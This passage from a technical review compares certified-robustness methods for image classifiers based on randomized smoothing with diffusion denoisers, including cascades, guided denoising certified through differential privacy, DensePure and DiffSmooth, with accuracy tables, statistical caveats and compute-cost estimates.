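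When the cascade abstains, a system can fall back on the plain classifier's label. With this fallback, ImageNet accuracy was 83.2%, close to the plain classifier's 85.2%. But the fallback labels carry no guarantee, and an attacker who can cause an abstention can then attack the undefended classifier.

### Learning which σ to use

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* replaces the cascade with a second network that predicts the best σ for each image. The ordinary certificate stays valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To prove this, the method also smooths the second network, which gives a certified radius within which the predicted σ does not change. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each certificate uses half of the permitted error α.

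The paper tests both methods on ImageNet with the larger BEiT classifier and two candidate levels, 0.5 and 1.0. Certified accuracy (%) was:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 alone | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 alone | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Predicted σ, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

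Predicting σ beats the cascade by 3 to 7 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but loses by 8 points at radius 2.0. A radius of 2.0 requires the second network to choose σ = 1.0 on about 98% of its own noisy copies, a demanding condition in addition to the classifier's. The paper attributes the cascade's weakness at the middle radii to its use of the largest σ that gives an answer, even when a smaller one would give a larger radius.

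Up to radius 1.5, neither method does better than σ = 0.5 alone, except that the cascade gains 0.6 points at radius zero. Using σ = 0.5 alone also needs no fine-tuning. Adapting σ is therefore worthwhile mainly when one system has to be accurate on ordinary images and also certify some of them at radii above 1.6.

### Discarding unsure copies

Another adaptation is to drop the noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and take the vote among the rest. This would remove many badly denoised images, but Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting the resulting share into the usual formula can give false radii. The share is a class's votes divided by the number of surviving copies, and an attack can change both.

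If only 10% of copies are kept, and 90% of those are classified as "cat" and the rest as "fox", the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But over all copies, "cat" has 9% and "fox" has 1%, so the valid radius is half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.09) and Φ⁻¹(0.01), or 0.49σ. Keeping the discarded copies in the denominator corrects the error.

Khilji and colleagues tested a published filter that keeps a copy only if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the invalid calculation gave 60.1% certified accuracy. The valid one gave 32.0%, which is lower than the 39.2% from ordinary smoothing without a filter. For 12 of 128 selected images, they also found an image inside the claimed radius that received a different label.

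### Feeding the image back into the denoiser

Adaptive diffusion denoised smoothing (ADDS), the method of Shpilevskiy and colleagues, starts from pure noise and runs the reverse diffusion process from the beginning. At each step, the network predicts a clean image x̂, and the method moves that prediction towards the real input x:

x̂ ← (1 − s) · x̂ + s · x

The guidance scale s is between 0 and 1. The step then mixes x̂ with the current noisy state x_t and adds fresh noise of variance v.

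The standard smoothing proof does not cover guided denoising, because it requires the image to reach the base classifier only through one noisy copy. Guidance uses the image again at every guided step, including any change an attacker has made to it. With full guidance and almost no fresh noise, the process would return the attacked image.

The solution comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a randomized procedure can reveal about its input. It is usually used to publish statistics without exposing any one person's record. Shpilevskiy and colleagues use a version called Gaussian differential privacy, which compares two neighbouring inputs, here two images at most r apart. A procedure is μ-private if working out from its output which of the two inputs produced it is at least as hard as working out whether a single draw came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1).

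Adding noise of standard deviation σ to an image is (r/σ)-private, since moving the image by r moves the centre of the noise by r/σ standard deviations. If a μ-private procedure returns a label with probability p on the original image, it returns the same label with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ) on the moved image. Setting μ = r/σ gives the usual certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

Certifying ADDS therefore comes down to showing that the whole guided process is (r/σ)-private:

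1. **Cost of one step.** Given x_t, only the guidance term depends on the image. In the next state, x̂ has the weight A = √ᾱ_t′ · β / (1 − ᾱ_t), where t′ is the next timestep and β = 1 − ᾱ_t/ᾱ_t′. Moving the image by r thus moves the mean of the next state by A · s · r, and the step is μ-private with μ = A · s · r / √v.
2. **Adding up.** The squares of the μ values add. Two looks at an image with noise σ√2 reveal as much as one look with noise σ.
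3. **Budget.** The network predicts v as it goes, so nobody knows the costs in advance. A result called a privacy filter allows this, provided that the total never exceeds a limit fixed beforehand. ADDS keeps a running sum of A²s²/v for every colour value and stops guiding when it reaches 1/σ².
4. **After the budget.** The remaining denoising and the classifier use only the state reached so far, so they reveal nothing more about the image.

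The pseudocode starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². At σ = 2.0, code that follows the pseudocode would use twice the permitted budget, and the true radius would be smaller than the reported one by a factor of √2.

If each step uses the smaller of the two possible variances, the amount of the budget that a fully guided step uses simplifies to the increase in ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ). The budget then runs out exactly at the timestep that matches σ, where the state is an ordinary noisy copy of the image. With s = 0.8, each step uses 64% as much of the budget, so guidance can continue until the noise is down to 0.8σ. However, only 80% of the signal in that state comes from the image, and the other 20% comes from the network's predictions, some of which it made when its input was almost all noise.

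An earlier method by some of the same researchers, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, used this kind of accounting for two-step models with noise levels fixed in advance. In 2026, Khilji and colleagues applied adaptive composition to processes in which the effect of an attack on each step may depend on earlier steps. They used it to certify simulated robot controllers, not for image denoising.

### ADDS on ImageNet

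Shpilevskiy and colleagues used s = 0.8 at σ = 1.0 and 1.5, and 0.9 at σ = 2.0, with 20 evenly spaced steps. When the budget runs out, the process can either continue with random unguided steps or jump to a clean image in one step. Votes cover only the unguided part, because repeating the guided part would use the budget again. The table shows certified accuracy at radius zero, then clean accuracy, in per cent on 250 images:

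| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 / 69.6 | 38.4 / 55.2 | 26.8 / 46.8 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 / 68.4 | 45.6 / 55.2 | 31.2 / 45.2 |
| ADDS, random finish | 58.8 / 68.8 | 40.8 / 58.0 | 27.6 / 47.6 |
| ADDS, random finish, five votes | 60.4 / 68.8 | 46.8 / 57.2 | 32.0 / 46.8 |
| ADDS, one-step finish | 61.2 / 70.0 | 44.8 / 60.0 | 31.2 / 48.0 |

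At σ = 1.0, guidance does not improve certified accuracy. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0, ADDS with five votes is 8.4 and 5.2 points ahead of one-step denoising, respectively, but only three and two images ahead of DensePure with five votes. The one-step finish is more useful because, without any voting, it certifies almost as many images as the versions with five votes and has the highest clean accuracy at every σ.

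These gains occur at noise levels that few users would choose. Someone who mainly wants accuracy at radius zero would use σ = 1.0 or less, and σ = 1.5 is worth using only for large radii. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' plots for σ = 1.5 and 2.0, ADDS with a one-step finish also beats the other methods without voting at larger radii, but the lead of one-vote ADDS with a random finish over one-step denoising shrinks there. They tuned the guidance scale and the number of steps at σ = 1.0 and 1.5, and do not say whether they used separate images for this.

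### Wrong-class content

Guidance cannot restore detail that noise at σ would have erased, because the budget guarantees that the whole process reveals no more about which of two images it started from than one noisy copy would. At σ = 1.0, every such procedure confuses the two dog breeds that differ by 1.73 at least 19% of the time if both are equally common, which is the error rate of a perfect classifier of noisy copies. Guidance can only present the available information in a clearer image, and it invents some content in the process. Shpilevskiy and colleagues acknowledge that this could turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat.

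The cascade can recover such detail because it classifies the image again with less noise. At σ = 0.25, the two equally common breeds are almost never confused. But the cascade reaches this noise level only if no class has a majority at the higher levels, and the recovered label has a radius of at most 0.8. The cascade therefore helps with images that high noise makes ambiguous, but not with those for which the denoiser keeps returning the same wrong class. The anti-consistency loss targets the latter images, but it removed only about a fifth of the confident errors in the CIFAR-10 test.

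## Comparing the gains and the computing cost on equal terms

Every method beats some baseline in its own paper's experiments, but those experiments differ in classifier, test images and computing budget. DensePure and DiffSmooth are the easiest pair to compare on ImageNet because both papers use the same diffusion model, a large BEiT classifier, 10,000 outer samples and the same three noise levels. Neither paper tests the other's method, so the comparison has to combine figures from the two papers.

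### BEiT on ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with the best settings at each radius:

| Method | Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as Carlini and colleagues reported it | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One step, as Xiao and colleagues reran it | 500 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
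| DiffSmooth | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| Noise-trained BEiT, no denoiser | 500 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |

DensePure and DiffSmooth both beat one-step denoising at every radius, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. At radius 1.5, DiffSmooth gains 14.9 points over the original one-step figure but only 6.0 over the rerun in *DensePure*. Its average gain over the five radii is 9.9 points against the original figures and 5.0 against the rerun. *DiffSmooth* quotes the original figures, while *DensePure* compares against its own rerun, so the gains reported in *DensePure* are more trustworthy.

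The last row shows the BEiT that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on noisy photographs, certified without a diffusion model. From radius 1.5 upwards, it matches or slightly exceeds the original one-step figures. For anyone who can train on noisy images, the relevant comparison is therefore how much the denoiser adds to that classifier, which is between 6 and 15 points with DiffSmooth.

The table omits the fine-tuned and adaptive methods because their results aren't directly comparable. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller ViT, which reached 39.4% at radius 2.0, within sampling error of DensePure's 42.2%. It used one diffusion call per noisy copy instead of 400, but was 7 and 8 points behind at radii 1.0 and 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a small BEiT and only 100 test images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* used a large BEiT, but its one-step baseline at σ = 0.5 reached only 34.8%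 at radius 1.5, where the other two groups measured 38.1% and 47.0%. Those three results for nominally the same method span 12 points, more than DensePure's gain at that radius.

### Differences that can look like a gain

With 500 test images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference between two such results on separate samples has a standard error of about 3 points. DensePure's leads over DiffSmooth range from 0.6 to 4.6 points, so each is weak evidence on its own.

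A comparison on the same images can be much more precise, because only the images that exactly one method certifies affect the difference. If the first method alone certifies A images and the second alone certifies B, the standard error of the difference is about √(A + B) / n, where n is the number of test images. DensePure's lead of 3.8 points at radius 1.0 is 19 of the 500 test images. If that came from 29 images against 10, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the lead would be convincing, but if it came from 119 against 100, the standard error would be 3 points. Papers usually print only the totals, so publishing the certified radius of every test image would help.

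The two one-step baseline experiments at σ = 0.5 have nearly equal accuracy at radius zero (77.1% and 77.2%), but the gap grows to 4.0 points at radius 0.5, 5.5 at radius 1.0 and 8.9 at radius 1.5. This pattern suggests that something made the labels of different noisy copies agree more often in the rerun, such as how the program resizes images between the denoiser and the classifier. A sample of easier photographs would probably have raised accuracy at radius zero too. The cause can't be determined from the papers.

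**Image resolution.** The diffusion model works on 256 × 256 images, while Carlini and colleagues state their radii for 224 × 224. Enlarging an image from 224 to 256 pixels a side makes a smooth change to it 1.14 times as large in ℓ2 distance, because the change then covers 31% more pixels. A radius of 1.5 measured at the larger size therefore corresponds to about 1.31 at the smaller one. On Carlini and colleagues' curve at σ = 0.5, that difference in radius changes certified accuracy by about 6 points. The classifier's input size can also differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, their BEiT classifier receives 224 × 224 images, while the one in the original one-step experiment received 512 × 512.

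Many older ImageNet results used 100,000 outer samples, which helps at radii close to the sampling cap. Cohen and colleagues' classifier certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0 in their own paper and 10.4% in Zhang and colleagues' rerun with 10,000 samples.

**The best setting at each radius.** The DiffSmooth row above mixes five systems, from σ = 0.25 with σ′ = 0.12 to σ = 1.0 with σ′ = 1.0. Here are single systems at fixed noise:

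| System | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, DensePure | 80.2 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5, DiffSmooth, σ′ = 0.25 | 79.2 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 52.8 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0, one step, rerun | 64.6 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| σ = 1.0, DensePure | 67.8 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| σ = 1.0, DiffSmooth, σ′ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 22.6 |

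At σ = 1.0, DensePure is 3 to 7 points ahead of DiffSmooth at every radius. DiffSmooth beats the rerun of the one-step method only at radii of 1.5 and above, and is 3 points below it at radius zero. A user who wants one system for both small and large radii would see a larger difference between the two methods than in the table of best results at each radius.

### Time per image

*DiffSmooth* gives timings on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Denoising 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image once each takes 553 seconds, and classifying the results with a ResNet-50 takes another 11. The figures that Carlini and colleagues give for a faster card come to about 470 seconds, if their 1.5 seconds is the time for a batch of 32 images. Xiao and colleagues give no timings for DensePure, but its cost follows from the number of diffusion calls, which is K × b for each noisy copy:

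| Method | Diffusion calls per certificate | Denoising | ResNet-50 classifier | One prediction from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10,000 | 9 min | 11 s | 6 s |
| DiffSmooth, m = 5 | 10,000 | 9 min | 55 s | 6 s |
| DiffSmooth, m = 21 | 10,000 | 9 min | 4 min | 8 s |
| DensePure, K = 10, b = 2 | 200,000 | 3.1 hours | 2 min | 2 min |
| DensePure, K = 40, b = 10 | 4,000,000 | 61 hours | 7 min | 37 min |

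DiffSmooth with 21 local draws takes 776 seconds per image, and DensePure at its full setting takes about 285 times as long. On a single GPU, certifying 500 test images at one noise level takes 3.3 days with one-step denoising, 4.5 days with DiffSmooth, about 65 days with DensePure's small setting and 3.5 years with its full setting. The accuracy figures for DensePure come from the full setting. Xiao and colleagues show results for the small setting only in plots, with convolutional classifiers.

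The classifier column understates the time BEiT takes. BEiT-large needs roughly 15 times as much arithmetic per 224 × 224 image as a ResNet-50. If time rose in proportion, DiffSmooth would take a little over an hour per certificate with 21 draws and about 23 minutes with 5. Large transformers usually use a graphics card more efficiently than a ResNet does, so the real times are probably shorter. Even so, the 776-second figure does not apply to the row of the accuracy table where DiffSmooth looks best.

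DensePure can run faster without changing any label. All K runs start from the same noisy copy, so the first diffusion call is identical in each and needs to be computed only once. This reduces the calls per copy from Kb to 1 + K(b − 1). With K = 40 and b = 10 the saving is small, from 400 calls to 361, but with K = 10 and b = 2 the calls fall from 20 to 11, and the certificate takes 1.7 hours instead of 3.1.

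A program can also stop a vote once no other class can catch up. If the first 21 of 40 draws agree, the remaining 19 cannot change the result. If the early draws agree like this for every noisy copy, the full setting takes about 29 hours and the small one just over an hour. The certificate is unaffected because the base classifier returns the same label it would return after all K draws.

CIFAR-10 images are small enough that even DensePure is practical. Zhang and colleagues report that denoising 100,000 copies once takes 90 seconds. At that rate, DensePure takes 10 hours per image in its full setting and 30 minutes in its small one, while DiffSmooth with 21 draws takes 4 minutes.

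With the same compute as the small DensePure setting, the one-step method could also use 200,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 10,000. This would make little difference at radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0, where the share of copies that can be mislabeled while the image stays certified rises only from 1.8% to 2.2%. At radius 3.0, that share rises from 0.03% to 0.11%. One-step denoising with more copies might therefore achieve part of DensePure's 6.8-point gain at radius 3.0 with less compute.

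### The one-time cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves computation from certification to training. Jang and colleagues trained for 51 hours on four RTX A6000 cards for each noise level, or 204 GPU-hours. The DiffSmooth timings were measured on the same model of card, so the two can be compared directly. Five passes over 1.28 million photographs with two noisy copies each require 12.8 million denoisings, which would take 197 GPU-hours at Zhang and colleagues' speed. Nearly all the training time therefore goes to the diffusion model.

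After fine-tuning, each certificate takes as much computation as with the one-step method. Compared with the full DensePure setting, the savings offset the computation used for training after four images. Compared with K = 10 and b = 2, they do so after about 70 images, or about 130 if the program reuses the first diffusion call.

DiffSmooth also requires training when no suitable classifier exists. Zhang and colleagues trained BEiT for 30 epochs, which amounts to 38 million training images per noise level, but none of these images needs denoising.

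### Tests with a fixed number of predictions

DiffSmooth with m = 21 makes 21 times as many classifier calls as the one-step method. To check that the extra calls do not explain the whole gain, Zhang and colleagues also held the total number of predictions at 10,000 on ImageNet and split it between outer samples and local draws. The results for BEiT were:

| Radius | One step, N = 10,000, original figures | DiffSmooth, N = 10,000, m = 21 | DiffSmooth, N = 2,000, m = 5 | DiffSmooth, N = 1,000, m = 10 | DiffSmooth, N = 500, m = 20 |
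|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| 1.0 | 54.3 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| 1.5 | 38.1 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| 2.0 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
| 2.5 | – | 31.4 | 25.7 | – | – |

These settings require much less computation than the one-step method, although the paper describes the two as equal. Denoising takes most of the time, and the number of denoisings falls with N. With a ResNet-50, N = 2,000 and m = 5 would take about two minutes, compared with more than nine for the one-step method. With these settings, DiffSmooth still matches or beats the original one-step figures at every radius. Compared with Xiao and colleagues' rerun, it is level at radius 1.0, 7 points behind at 1.5 and 4 points ahead at 2.0.

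The ResNet-50 results allow a cleaner comparison because Zhang and colleagues ran the one-step method themselves with an ordinary ResNet-50. Compared with that baseline, DiffSmooth with a Gaussian-trained ResNet-50, N = 2,000 and m = 5 had certified accuracy 2 points lower at radius zero and 6 to 9 points higher at radii from 0.5 to 2.5. On CIFAR-10, cutting N from 100,000 to 20,000 and m from 21 to 5 to fit a budget of 100,000 predictions lowered the SmoothAdv classifier's certified accuracy by at most 3 points at any radius up to 2.0.

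In the ImageNet results, the row for the ResNet-50 trained with SmoothAdv lists N = 20,000 with m = 5, which is 100,000 predictions, or ten times the stated budget. This is almost certainly a misprint for N = 2,000, because N = 20,000 with m = 5 is the setting in the CIFAR-10 test. The accuracies also fit N = 2,000. At radius 1.5 the row lists 33.8%, while the same classifier reaches 39.6% with N = 10,000, and doubling the number of samples should not lower accuracy by nearly 6 points.

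Some BEiT figures can't come from 500 images. One image in 500 is 0.2%, so every accuracy should end in an even digit, but the figures from radius 1.5 upwards, such as 40.1 and 34.9, end in odd digits. Those runs may have used a different number of images, and a difference of a point or two between their results isn't meaningful.

### Why few outer samples rule out large radii

The result at radius 1.5 drops sharply, from 53.0% to about 40%, because using fewer copies lowers the largest possible radius. With 10,000 copies, the best result comes from σ = 0.5, where the limit is 1.60. With 2,000 copies, that limit falls to 1.35, so no image can reach radius 1.5 at σ = 0.5, however good the classifier is. The user has to switch to σ = 1.0, where fewer images keep the right label.

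Fewer samples also leave less room for wrong labels at radii below the limit. The table uses α = 0.001, and its last column is for a radius of exactly 2σ, such as 1.0 at σ = 0.5:

| N | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 | Wrong labels allowed at radius 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.21σ | 1.11 | 2.21 | 2 (0.4%) |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 2.46 | 9 (0.9%) |
| 2,000 | 2.70σ | 1.35 | 2.70 | about 25 (1.3%) |
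| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 3.20 | about 180 (1.8%) |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.90 | 3.81 | about 2,130 (2.1%) |

Using 2,000 copies instead of 10,000 cuts the denoising by four fifths but lowers DiffSmooth's certified accuracy by 1.6 points at radius 0.5 and 3.2 points at radius 1.0. Each of these radii is 2σ at the noise level that works best for it. The saving is worthwhile when tuning σ′ or comparing classifiers. The final certificates can then use 10,000 copies or more, on images not used for tuning.

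### Choosing a method

The target radius is the first thing to decide because it determines the noise level. With 10,000 copies, σ = 0.25 is the natural choice for radii up to about 0.6, σ = 0.5 for radii up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 for larger radii. The other choices depend on access to the classifier and on how many images need certificates.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Cost per certificate on one RTX A6000 |
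|---|---|---|
| The classifier accepts queries only, radius up to 0.6 | One-step denoising | 9 min |
| The classifier accepts queries only, radius 1.0 to 2.0 | DensePure with K = 10 and b = 2, reusing the first call | 1.7 hours |
| A handful of images, where accuracy matters more than time | DensePure with K = 40 and b = 10 | 29 to 61 hours |
| A noise-trained classifier exists, or training one is possible | DiffSmooth with m = 5 | 10 min with a ResNet-50 |
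| Weights are available and hundreds of images need certificates | Fine-tuning on denoised images, then one step | 9 min, after about 200 hours of training per σ |
| No time for a diffusion model at prediction | A noise-trained classifier alone | seconds to a few minutes |

At small radii, the case for anything beyond one-step denoising is weak. At radius 0.5, DensePure gains 3.8 points over the rerun baseline but uses 400 times as many diffusion calls. The extra computation is easier to justify between radii 1.0 and 2.0, where the gain is 7 to 11 points.

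For radii above about 2.5 at σ = 1.0, increasing the number of outer samples should come before any other improvement, because an image may fall short of the target radius only because too few samples were drawn. Denoising 100,000 copies once takes about an hour and a half, which is less time than the small DensePure setting takes.

A system that has to answer in seconds cannot use voting over many denoised images. Even with 100 copies per prediction, DensePure takes two minutes at the small setting and 37 minutes at the full one. The remaining denoising options are the one-step procedure with a fine-tuned classifier and DiffSmooth. Users with the resources to train a large network on noisy images can also consider the method of Lei and colleagues, which needs no denoiser.

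The published results for DiffSmooth and fine-tuning are too close, and the experimental set-ups too different, to rank the two methods in advance. A pilot can rank them for a particular classifier. Running both on the same 200 images, with 2,000 noisy copies of each image, takes about six hours of denoising per method. Counting the images that only one method certifies gives a more precise comparison than results from two separate papers.
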